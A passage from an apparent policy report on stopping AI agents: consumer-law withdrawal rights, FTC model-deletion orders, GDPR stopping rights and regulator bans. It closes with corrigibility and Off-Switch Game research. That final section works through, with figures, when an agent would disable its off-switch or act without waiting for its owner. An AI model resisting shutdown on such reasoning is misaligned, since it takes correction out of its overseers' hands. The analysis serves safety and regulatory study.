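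The second control guards against accidental withdrawals. It makes stopping slightly slower, but the delay is worthwhile for a contract with a 14-day withdrawal window. ISO 13850, by contrast, requires that a single action be enough to stop a machine. An agent that is sending payments falls between these cases. One possible compromise is to pause it on the first press and ask for confirmation only before deleting anything.

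The Dutch regulator ACM lets businesses decide what the button looks like but does not let them require customers to create an account to use it. Traders that fail to comply risk fines and an automatic extension of the cooling-off period to a year. The extension is a clever penalty because it benefits the affected customers directly and starts without an investigation, though it is less useful to customers who never learn of it.

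A directive binds people only through national law, which countries don't always pass on time. Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* noted, as the June date approached, that Belgium had not yet transposed the directive. The button is too new for anyone to know whether it makes people withdraw more often. It removes the obstruction that Luguri and Strahilevitz studied, but it can't help a consumer who doesn't know that something is wrong.

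### "Click to cancel" in the United States

Sellers can keep charging for a subscription for years after a cooling-off right has expired. They benefit from what American regulators call a negative option, in which the seller treats the customer's silence as agreement to pay. In October 2024 the FTC adopted a "click to cancel" rule against the common abuses. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On Updates To Negative Option Marketing Rule* (2026) explains that under the rule, cancelling had to be as easy as signing up and available through the same medium, so someone who had joined online would not have to phone a call centre to leave.

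The rule never fully took effect. The U.S. Court of Appeals, Eighth Circuit (2025) struck it down on July 8, 2025, shortly before businesses had to comply with all of it. The court ruled on procedural grounds, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis, required by Congress, of the rule's costs, benefits and alternatives. The agency chose not to appeal, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026).

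A 1973 rule covering plans such as product-of-the-month clubs remained in force. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) estimates that about 25 sellers are subject to it. That notice, published in March 2026, also restarted the rulemaking process by asking the public whether a new rule is necessary. Kelley Drye reports that complaints about negative options rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. These figures are a poor guide to the size of the problem, because some of the increase may reflect publicity about the issue and most annoyed subscribers never write to a regulator.

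In the meantime, companies were still bound by the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires online sellers to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. The FTC has brought cases over subscriptions against Amazon, Adobe and Uber, among others. In the Amazon case, which began in June 2023, it alleged that cancelling a Prime membership online took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, and that Amazon itself called the process "Iliad". Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025, two months after the court struck down the new rule.

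A determined enforcer can win a large penalty under a vague duty, but this one took more than two years, and until then subscribers had to work out for themselves how to cancel. Under a precise design requirement, companies know in advance what to build. The American version failed on procedural grounds, and cities and states have begun to introduce their own rules. New York City's click-to-cancel rule took effect on October 1, 2026, and SlashGear's *Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US* (2026) cites the city's estimate that it could save residents up to $162.5 million a year.

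The European Commission plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026. Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026), in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, recommend that the Act include an easy way to cancel subscriptions and a standard button, modelled on the withdrawal button, for opting out of personalised advertising. They also suggest, more usefully for AI agents, that the law should consider everyone in the chain, including app stores and payment services, because the firm that takes the money may not be the one that runs the service. Apple, TikTok and other companies supported the project, though the views are the authors' own.

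Cancelling a subscription is a weak way to stop an AI agent. It prevents the next charge, but subscribers commonly keep the service until the end of the month they have paid for, so a misbehaving agent may remain available to them for weeks after they cancel.

### Ordering a company to delete its model

Consumer law has produced one remedy that applies to the AI system itself. The FTC can seek an order to destroy a model, as well as the data used to build it, when the company collected or used that data deceptively. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with making a wrongdoer hand over illegal profits.

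Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. The FTC alleged that the feature was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off until April 2019. The company also used faces extracted from users' photos to develop recognition technology that it sold to businesses, and it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete the photos from closed accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces that it had made without consent, and any face-recognition models or algorithms that it had developed with users' photos.

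If an individual user had closed an account or asked for a refund, the model would still have gone on recognising faces. The order applied to the model itself, wherever the company was using it. By then, Everalbum's business had become Paravision, which said that it had already released a new model in September 2020 without any of the users' data, so deleting the old one probably had little effect on its business.

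The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's complaint of December 2023, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In one five-day period, the system issued more than 900 alerts for the same person in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle. A settlement that became final in 2024 banned Rite Aid from using the technology for security purposes for five years. The company also had to delete the images and any models or algorithms derived from them, and tell outside firms that had received the material to do the same.

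Here too the company had switched the system off years before the order. Deletion orders have therefore done less to stop ongoing harm than to deprive companies of what they gained and discourage others. Both cases settled, so neither tested whether the FTC could force deletion on a company that fought it in court.

It is also hard to verify that a model has been deleted. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The company could be prosecuted for lying in it, but the agency would still not learn of a backup the company had forgotten. Customers may hold copies, and engineers may have used the model as the starting point for another or trained a new model on its outputs. The company must delete those later models too only if the order defines what must be deleted broadly enough to cover them.

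Inspecting the weights of a company's surviving models cannot alone prove that the company has removed someone's data. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) that training with a given record and training without it can lead to the same weights. An investigator also needs records of how the company trained each model and on what data, and the company under investigation keeps those records. A duty to maintain them from the start would make deletion orders much easier to check.

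### When an agent has done the buying

In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher imagine a consumer who wakes up to find that an AI shopping agent has switched their car insurance, rebooked a holiday and ordered running shoes. They point out that consumer law assumes a person deliberates at some point in the transaction. The cooling-off right still works fairly well without that assumption, because it applies after the purchase and doesn't depend on how the decision was made. The 1985 directive was a response to surprise sales, and a purchase that an agent makes overnight can also surprise the consumer.

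How much the right helps depends on what the agent bought. The table covers purchases that bind the consumer and fall under EU rules.

| The agent's purchase | Can the consumer withdraw? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoes from stock | Yes, within 14 days of delivery | Usually the return postage |
| Running shoes made to the consumer's measurements | No | The whole price |
| A hotel room for fixed dates | No, unless the hotel's own terms allow it | Possibly the whole price |
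| A new car insurance policy | Generally yes, within 14 days | The old policy stays cancelled |
| A film to stream at once | No, if the consumer agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged losing the right | The whole price |
| Gold at the market price | No | Any fall in its value |

The insurance is the most dangerous of these, even though the consumer can withdraw from it. Withdrawal ends the new policy without reviving the old one, so a person who rushes to undo the agent's mistake could be driving uninsured. To reach a safe state, they would need a replacement policy before withdrawing.

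A consumer loses the right to withdraw from a purchase of digital content, such as a film, by agreeing to an immediate start, typically by ticking a box before paying. An agent told to complete the purchase will probably tick the box and so give up its owner's right to withdraw. The trader could reply that the owner chose to use an agent. It is also unclear whether the purchase itself would bind the owner. Under the European Union directive, an online order that costs money binds consumers only if the trader made sure that they explicitly acknowledged the obligation to pay. If an agent pressed the button, a court would have to decide whether the consumer had acknowledged that obligation. The court might well treat the agent's click as the owner's, since otherwise no trader could safely sell to an agent.

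Agents could also use the withdrawal function, which would help people who never get round to returning things. But its confirmation step protects against human slips, and an agent could fill in the form by mistake and confirm it within the same second.

A right to withdraw would be poorly suited to the case of the household agent that paid a roofer its owner had never hired. If the agent made a contract online, the owner could withdraw within 14 days, and the roofer would have to refund the instalment already paid. She would still owe for any work done if the roofer had obtained an express request to start early. If there was never a contract, she could not withdraw from it and would need to rely on the ordinary law on mistaken payments. Either way, her notice would go to the roofer, and neither the bank nor the agent would have to act on it.

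She could also withdraw from her contract with the agent company if she signed up within the last 14 days. The European Union directive automatically ends ancillary contracts along with the main one, but only those for related purchases from the same trader or its partners. The agent's purchases from unrelated shops would stand unless she withdrew from each one separately, and a faulty agent can make purchases much faster than she can cancel them.

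Bartholomew and Becher propose that every shopping agent have an "off button" that lets users disable automation, before anything is bought, for purchases that carry personal or political meaning, such as a gift or a product under boycott. They are concerned more with autonomy than with malfunction, but the same control could keep an agent from buying things the user cannot cancel or return, such as hotel rooms and custom-made shoes. Preventing those purchases would be more useful than making other purchases easier to undo.

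### People outside the contract

Consumer rights of withdrawal belong only to the parties to a contract. A tenant whose landlord uses AI to screen applicants can't use them, because the contract for the software is between the landlord and its supplier. The girl whom Rite Aid's employees searched had made no agreement about face recognition. Only the FTC's order applied to the system that had misidentified her, and she had no power to make the agency seek it.

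Traders are third parties to the agent contract too, and withdrawal can hurt them. If a popular agent malfunctions and places five hundred unwanted orders with a small shop, every customer can withdraw without giving a reason, and the shop has to refund the standard delivery charges as well as the price. The shop has no right to make the agent company stop the orders, but it can block the agent from its website if it can tell which visitors are agents.

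## Data-protection rights to stop processing, 1978 to 2026

Data-protection law gives people rights even if they have no contract with the company they want to stop. If a landlord's screening software rejects a tenant, she can make demands of whoever decided to use the software, because it has used her personal data. In the European Union, her rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Under the GDPR, the "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and "processing" is almost any use of that data, including storage.

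Several articles of the GDPR let people make a controller stop processing their data. Another restricts decisions that software makes alone, an idea four decades older than the GDPR.

### From a French ban to article 22

In 1974 a newspaper revealed that the French government was planning to link its files on citizens through a single identifying number. The scandal led to a data-protection act in 1978. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces how the act came to include a rule on automated decisions. The government's 1976 draft barred only courts and public authorities from judging a person's behaviour solely on the basis of automated processing. Parliament extended the ban to private decisions and made it stricter for courts, so that a judge could not base a decision even partly on a computer-generated profile.

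French legislators were mostly guarding against systems that did not yet exist in France. They had heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States. In their report, they feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer" but conceded that human decisions can be wrong too.

It is unclear how well anyone obeyed the ban. The same act required official authorisation for databases about people, but a 2011 parliamentary review found that more than a quarter of police databases had never received it (cited in Kayser-Bril, 2019, *France*). This duty was separate from the ban, but the police evidently felt able to ignore part of the act for years.

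France insisted on a similar rule in the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995. The European Commission supported the idea partly because, as Djeffal recounts, it thought a machine's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, a warning it made in 1992. Article 15 of the Directive gave everyone the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them if it was based solely on automated processing that evaluated such things as their creditworthiness or performance at work. There were exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. Because of the word "solely", a company could also try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommended. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank that surveyed cases on automated decisions, the rule was scarcely enforced before the GDPR.

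Article 22 of the GDPR kept the word "solely" and added an exception for explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or on consent, it also gave the person at least the right to have a human intervene, to give her own view and to contest the outcome.

Because article 22 grants a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, lawyers disagreed about whether a person had to invoke it. Djeffal points out that if the rule binds a company only after somebody complains, the company may break it and hope that nobody does. In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The ruling in substance returned to the French approach, with exceptions.

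### Five ways to stop the use of personal data

The GDPR's stopping rights differ in who can use them and in what the controller can say in reply.

| Right | Who may use it | What must stop | When | What the controller may answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of consent, article 7(3) | Anyone who gave consent | Processing that relies on that consent | On withdrawal | That other processing has a different legal basis |
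| Erasure, article 17 | Anyone whose data the controller no longer needs, holds unlawfully or held on a consent now withdrawn, among other grounds | All use, because the controller deletes the data | Without undue delay | That it needs the data for free expression, a legal duty, certain public interests or legal claims |
| Restriction, article 18 | Anyone who disputes the data's accuracy, has a pending objection or wants the data kept as evidence | Almost all use except storage | Without undue delay | That no ground applies, or that a permitted use remains, such as a legal claim |
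| Objection, article 21 | Anyone whose data the controller uses for a public task or its "legitimate interests" | The use objected to | Without undue delay | That compelling grounds outweigh the person's interests, except in direct marketing |
| Automated decisions, article 22 | Anyone facing a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The making of that decision by software alone | No request needed | That a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consented |

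For a request under articles 17 to 22, the controller must tell the person within one month what it has done. It can take two more months if the request is complex or it has received many requests. A controller that refuses must explain why and tell the person that she can complain to a regulator or go to court. It may refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it has to prove that they are. A month is much too long for someone who has just lost her income because software closed her account, though it is reasonable for clearing out an old customer file.

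Withdrawing consent is faster because it is a power in Hohfeld's sense and needs no one's approval. It must also be as easy as giving consent. But controllers can often use data without consent, because a contract or a legal duty requires it or because they have a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. Withdrawing consent does not stop processing that rests on one of these other grounds.

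The right to object covers some of those cases. Someone whose data a company uses for its legitimate interests can object for reasons related to her situation, and the company must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds to continue. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which considerably helps people who cannot see inside the system. She can object to direct marketing without giving reasons, and the company must then stop even if it has compelling grounds to continue.

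Restriction pauses the use of personal data. If a woman disputes a lender's record that she owes money, she can require the lender to keep the record but stop using it while it checks. The lender must tell her before it lifts the restriction. Restriction preserves the evidence she needs in order to sue, which erasure might destroy. Few AI laws provide as carefully for the period before a dispute is resolved.

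### Deciding whether software made the decision

The German credit agency SCHUFA gives lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay. After a lender refused her credit, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete information she believed was wrong. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms. It argued that it merely supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions.

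The Court of Justice rejected that argument in its December 2023 judgment in SCHUFA (C-634/21), which also settled the dispute over prohibition. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the person would be left without protection, because the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen and the agency could deny having made the decision.

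The ruling makes it harder for a company to escape article 22 by splitting up the work. But the score falls outside article 22 if the lender weighs it properly against other evidence, so a court has to find out how the lender's staff actually use it.

An Austrian case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), concerned what a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her not creditworthy enough. In February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the material to a court or regulator, which would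 weigh the two sides' interests.

An explanation does not by itself stop processing, but a person who does not know why software rejected her can hardly contest the decision and may not realise that the data were wrong.

Courts in Amsterdam had to decide whether Uber's staff had really reviewed its decisions to dismiss several drivers. Uber had accused the drivers of fraud and closed their accounts. The drivers said that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that specialist staff had examined each case, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that human involvement in the dismissals had been little more than symbolic and that Uber had not shown that its staff could influence the outcome. In a separate judgment on the same day, the court found that the ride-hailing company Ola had also made automated decisions.

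About two and a half years into the litigation, the Court of Appeal ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how it had reached its decisions. Uber did not comply fully, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. Article 22 could be enforced against a large company, but too slowly to protect anyone's income.

The EU has since adopted a more direct rule for this kind of work in its Platform Work Directive, which lets only a human decide to suspend or end a worker's account. It also provides for human oversight and for review of decisions that automated systems take or support, as Ponce Del Castillo (2026) explains in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law, so nobody yet knows whether the reviewers will be more independent than Uber's were.

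### Looser rules in Britain and proposals in Brussels

Britain kept article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, British organisations have generally been free to make significant decisions by software alone. They must tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The act also defines a decision as solely automated when no human was meaningfully involved, which covers token human review, as in the Uber case, more explicitly than the GDPR does.

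The British rule mostly replaces a prohibition with a right to complain afterwards. This saves work for companies whose decisions nobody disputes. But people who have a good case and never complain are worse off, because their protection now depends on their own initiative.

The EU may also loosen its rule, though less. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which includes GDPR amendments that would make it easier for a company to claim that a contract requires an automated decision. At present, a bank that could easily have a loan officer decide may struggle to show that automation is necessary. In *How Europe's Digital Omnibus Could Gut Privacy Protections*, Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati (2026) argue that the change could make automated decisions the default.

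An early draft from the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, deleted the proposed change to article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the deletion. The Council's May draft restored part of the idea in an explanatory paragraph, under which a company may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. Where several automated methods would work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive. The EU's data-protection authorities want the law to state plainly that article 22 is a prohibition with exceptions, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

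The explanatory paragraph would have a narrower effect than its critics fear. A rejected borrower could still demand that a human look at her case, but she could no longer argue that the bank should not have automated the decision. That argument is the stronger one for anyone trying to stop the practice and not just overturn one result.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Parliament had not yet adopted one, so article 22 still applies as enacted. Another part of the Council's text, which could matter more for AI, would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). Companies would then not need consent, so people could not stop the processing by withdrawing it. People could still object under article 21, but the presumption would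 probably make it easier for companies to refuse.

### When a regulator stops the processing

Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets a national data-protection authority temporarily or permanently limit or ban data processing. A company that disobeys such an order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power on March 30, 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, gave people too little information and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day of the order.

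In April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to change before the order could be lifted. The company published more information, gave people a way to object to the use of their data for training and added an age check. ChatGPT returned on April 28. The order had stopped the service in Italy in a day, which individual requests could not have done, and it secured a right to object for people who had never asked for one.

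But the order covered only people in Italy, and the model kept running elsewhere. It also interrupted a great deal of harmless use. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of software developers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Italian developers' output fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered. Interest in tools for getting around the block rose sharply. These findings suggest that the disruption was brief, partly because people evaded the block.

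The case took much longer than the suspension. In late 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine, but Italian users had already lost a month of access in 2023. A regulator that must act before it knows all the facts will sometimes stop a system and later lose in court, which is a good reason to make such orders temporary and quick to review.

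Even a ban depends on the regulator being able to reach the company. In October 2022 the French authority fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting facial images of people in France without a legal basis and to delete those it already had. Clearview did not show that it had complied, and in 2023 the authority added a penalty of €5.2 million. Unlike OpenAI, which wanted to keep its Italian customers, Clearview had no business in France to lose.

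### A stop signal from the browser

Since 2020, Californians have been able to tell businesses not to sell their personal data. A later amendment extended this right to the sharing of data for advertising that follows people from one website to another. Consumers do not have to give a reason or prove who they are. A business must comply as soon as feasible and within 15 business days. It must then wait at least twelve months before asking the person to opt back in.

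Opting out separately on every website would take far too much time. California therefore requires businesses to obey a browser signal, the best known of which is the Global Privacy Control. It works in four steps:

1. The user switches the setting on once, or chooses a browser that has it on by default.
2. Each time the browser requests a page, it sends a short standard message saying that the user opts out.
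3. The website must treat the message as a valid opt-out for that browser and, if the user has logged in, for her account.
4. The website must show her that it has processed the opt-out, which has been compulsory since January 2026.

The message takes no effort after the first step, and no seller can surround it with the misleading screens that Luguri and Strahilevitz tested. It does not stop a business from using the data itself, however, even to train its own AI. (California has separate rules on automated decisions.)

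The state has enforced the duty to honour the signal. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that included ignoring it. In 2025 the health website Healthline paid $1.55 million after investigators found that it kept sharing data with advertisers after users had opted out. The data included the titles of articles that suggested a reader had a particular illness. Healthline had an opt-out form, but it did not work properly, and readers could not tell this from the page.

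From January 2027, California will require browser makers to offer the setting. The state has also built a single website where residents can ask all registered data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, to delete their information. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check the site for new requests at least every 45 days.

The EU has moved the other way. The Commission's 2025 proposal would have made browsers and websites support automatic consent and refusal (Mondaq, *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*). The member states removed that mechanism in June 2026. Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) cites technical difficulties and too little evidence about the effects on the economy and on people's rights. Their October text would instead make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees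 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Users would get fewer repeat requests but would still have to refuse each website separately.

Article 21(5) of the GDPR already allows people to object by automated means. In 2023 a Berlin court relied on this when it stopped LinkedIn from telling users that it did not respond to an older browser signal called Do Not Track. Europeans may therefore have a legal right to send such a signal, but no detailed rule on how companies must respond.

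### How often people use these rights and companies comply

In 2019 the Commission's Eurobarometer survey polled about 27,000 people across the EU on their data-protection rights. More than half had heard of the right to have data deleted, and about one in eight said they had used it. The right to object to direct marketing was the most used, at 24 percent. Only 41 percent had heard of a right to have a say in automated decisions, and fewer than one in ten had used it.

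The other nine were not necessarily content. Anyone can recognise an unwanted advertisement, but a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved. Some respondents had probably never faced a significant automated decision, and others may have faced one without realising.

People do use a right to stop processing when they can see the problem and know where to apply. In 2014 the Court of Justice recognised a right to have web addresses removed from searches for one's name, and over about five years people asked Google to remove 3.2 million of them. A study led by Google researchers found that 1,000 requesters, many of them businesses acting for others, made 16 percent of the requests. Professional help evidently makes a difference, and AI agents could make similar help much cheaper.

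Sending a request also does not guarantee that anything stops. In 2020 the American organisation Consumer Reports had volunteers try to opt out at 214 Californian data brokers. On 42.5 percent of the sites, at least one of three testers could not find the required link. In about 46 percent of attempts, volunteers were unsure whether their request had worked. These brokers trade in personal data, so they had more reason than most companies to make opting out difficult, and the law was only a few months old.

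Automatic signals work better but still fail often. In 2025 Consumer Reports tested 40 online retailers with the Global Privacy Control and found that 12 appeared to be ignoring it. Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos found a similar problem with cookie banners in Europe in 2020. Of the 560 websites they tested in detail, 27 recorded consent after the visitor had refused, and 54 percent had at least one suspected violation.

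All these tests examined signals and screens from outside the company, so none could establish whether a company stopped using data it already held. The figures therefore cover only the part of compliance that is easiest to check, and compliance elsewhere could well be worse.

### What an AI agent changes

All of these rights depend on personal data, so they mainly help people with a privacy interest, who may not be the people in danger. An agent that opens the wrong valve in a chemical plant may use no personal data, in which case the people living next to the plant could not use the GDPR to stop it. Yet a stranger whose name appears in an email that an agent has read might have a right to object.

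Whether a record counts as personal data can depend on which company in a chain holds it. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that, under recent EU case law, a record with the name replaced by a code may be personal data for the company that holds the key but not for an independent recipient that cannot reasonably identify anyone. The person would have none of these rights against that recipient, even if its software were causing the harm.

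These rights are a poor fit for the case of the household agent that paid an unknown roofer. The agent's owner has them because it uses her data. But the company that runs the agent would probably rely on its contract with her as the legal basis for processing, and the rights to withdraw consent and to object don't apply to processing that a contract requires. Article 22 might cover the decision to pay, but its exception for contracts might also apply.

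Restriction is her best chance. She could dispute the accuracy of the record showing that she hired the roofer, and the company would then have to stop using it while it checked. Under article 19 it would also have to tell the bank of the dispute, unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort. But the bank would not have to cancel the payment, and the company could take up to a month to respond, by which time the pending instalment would have long since settled.

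Some of the GDPR's design is still worth copying for agents. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, so an agent that starts with one tap should also stop with one. A disputed task could be frozen, with its records intact, until someone has checked it. The duty to notify recipients could become a duty to pass the stop command on to every service the agent has instructed. This would help with the divided control that Perez considers the main difficulty in stopping agents.

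In SCHUFA, the Court looked past the lender to the company whose output effectively determined the decision. A court could treat an agent's model similarly if the program around it carries out nearly everything the model proposes. Whether it would do so under article 22 of the GDPR is uncertain, and the case would still have to involve a decision about a person. Cooper, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU AI Act and GDPR*, note that automated decision-making systems also fall under the AI Act if they meet its definition of an AI system.

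A browser signal is probably the most promising model. An agent's owner could send one standard stop message that her bank, email provider and every other connected service had to recognise. The Californian tests suggest that many services would fail to obey it at first, and regulators would have to check that they complied. The message would also need better protection against forgery than an advertising opt-out, because a forged stop could leave her insurance unpaid, whereas a false opt-out is almost harmless.

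Agents could also exercise data rights for people who don't do so themselves. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, expect cheap agents that automatically refuse objectionable privacy terms. They cite research in which only 0.2 percent of software buyers opened the licence agreement for even a second, so agents could do much that people now neglect. They worry that companies that profit from data will supply lenient agents, and that app stores with the same interest will rank strict agents lower.

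A company flooded with automated requests would look for a way to refuse them. The Council's October position would let it treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention". Lewis Silkin gives the example of many near-identical requests sent only to cause harm. Requests that an agent writes for a thousand different people might look like that even if every one is sincere.

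Removing a person's data from a model is harder still. Under the May draft from the Council of the European Union, a developer who accidentally finds sensitive data in a model would normally have to erase it. If that meant re-engineering the model, the developer could instead prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. This is a sensible compromise for someone who mainly wants her medical history kept private, but it doesn't help someone who wants the model itself stopped. That person would need a regulator willing to order deletion, as the FTC did with Everalbum.

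## Research on whether off-switches work and whether people use them, 2015 to 2026

A legal rule about stopping an AI system achieves little if the system avoids being stopped or if nobody orders it stopped in time. Computer scientists and philosophers have mostly studied whether a capable system would interfere with its off-switch. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied the people who would have to use the switch.

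In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues took a first step towards a formal account of how a machine should respond to correction or shutdown. They called a machine "corrigible" if it tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair its safety measures and stays correctable as it changes. A machine can have a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. For example, a machine whose goal is to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch improves its chance of success.

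### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to keep its off-switch working. The game has one person and one machine. The machine moves first and can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or presses the switch. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

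Suppose a household agent is deciding whether to pay a bill. Paying is worth +10 to the owner if she owes the money and −20 if she does not, and the agent estimates a 60 percent chance that she owes it. Paying at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for the owner to decide and she never makes a mistake, she allows the payment only when she owes the money, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Waiting is best because her decision gives the agent information it lacks.

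If the owner decides wrongly one time in five, she allows a genuine bill 80 percent of the time and a false one 20 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still better than the alternatives. At this level of confidence, waiting stops being the best option only when she is wrong more than about 43 percent of the time.

The result changes if the agent is certain that its owner owes the money. Paying at once is then worth 10. Waiting for the owner is also worth 10 if she never errs, but only 8 if she errs one time in five, so in that case the agent does better to pay without waiting for her.

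| What the agent does | 60% confident, perfect owner | 60% confident, owner errs one time in five | Certain, perfect owner | Certain, owner errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays at once | −2 | −2 | 10 | 10 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for the owner | 6 | 3.2 | 10 | 8 |

The agent does not have to be completely certain to pay without asking. If its owner errs one time in five, waiting for the owner is best only while the agent's confidence is between about 33 and 89 percent. Below that range, the agent does better to switch itself off, which is safe but useless. Above it, the agent pays without asking. These calculations use the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong, so a convincing forged invoice could raise its confidence enough for it to pay without asking.

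Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a machine whose beliefs about the value of an action form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here Δ is the advantage of waiting over the best alternative, so the machine waits when Δ is positive. The term σ² E[π′] grows with the machine's uncertainty and with π′, which measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as the action gets better. The term |μ| Pr(C) is the loss the machine would expect if the person pressed the switch at random. It is the size of the machine's best guess multiplied by the probability that the person overrules it.

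A fixed error rate of one in five is crude, since most people take more care over a large payment than a small one. The original paper models a person who makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different method to reach a similar conclusion, that a machine with no uncertainty will disable its switch when the person is fallible.

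### When the machine knows more than the person

The basic game assumes that the person knows how good the action is, but an agent's owner often doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption and finds that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid shutdown. For example, an agent may be about to pay a roofer because it has read an email showing that he made an emergency repair while the owner was away. The owner would stop the payment because she has not seen the email, although she would approve it if she had. The agent could show her the email, but if the email is forged, the agent's private information has misled it.

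*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not value learning at all, or it might value learning but doubt that the person's response would reveal her real preferences. *The Off-Switch Game* also acknowledges that its machine has no other way to learn what the person wants. If it had one, it might disable the switch, gather the information elsewhere and then decide for itself.

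They think it would be irresponsible to show a big red off-switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a driverless car. Perez, by contrast, wants a connected oven to have a manual control that even a child can use. Both seem right, because stopping a car in traffic could hurt someone and switching off an oven would not.

A developer could make a machine defer more often by increasing its uncertainty, but the machine would then be less useful. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the machine had more actions to choose from. Companies have a commercial reason to make agents overconfident instead, because customers will probably prefer an agent that interrupts them less. A regulator could test for overconfidence by checking whether about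 95 percent of the payments that an agent rates as 95 percent likely to be correct are correct.

### What a machine learns from interruptions

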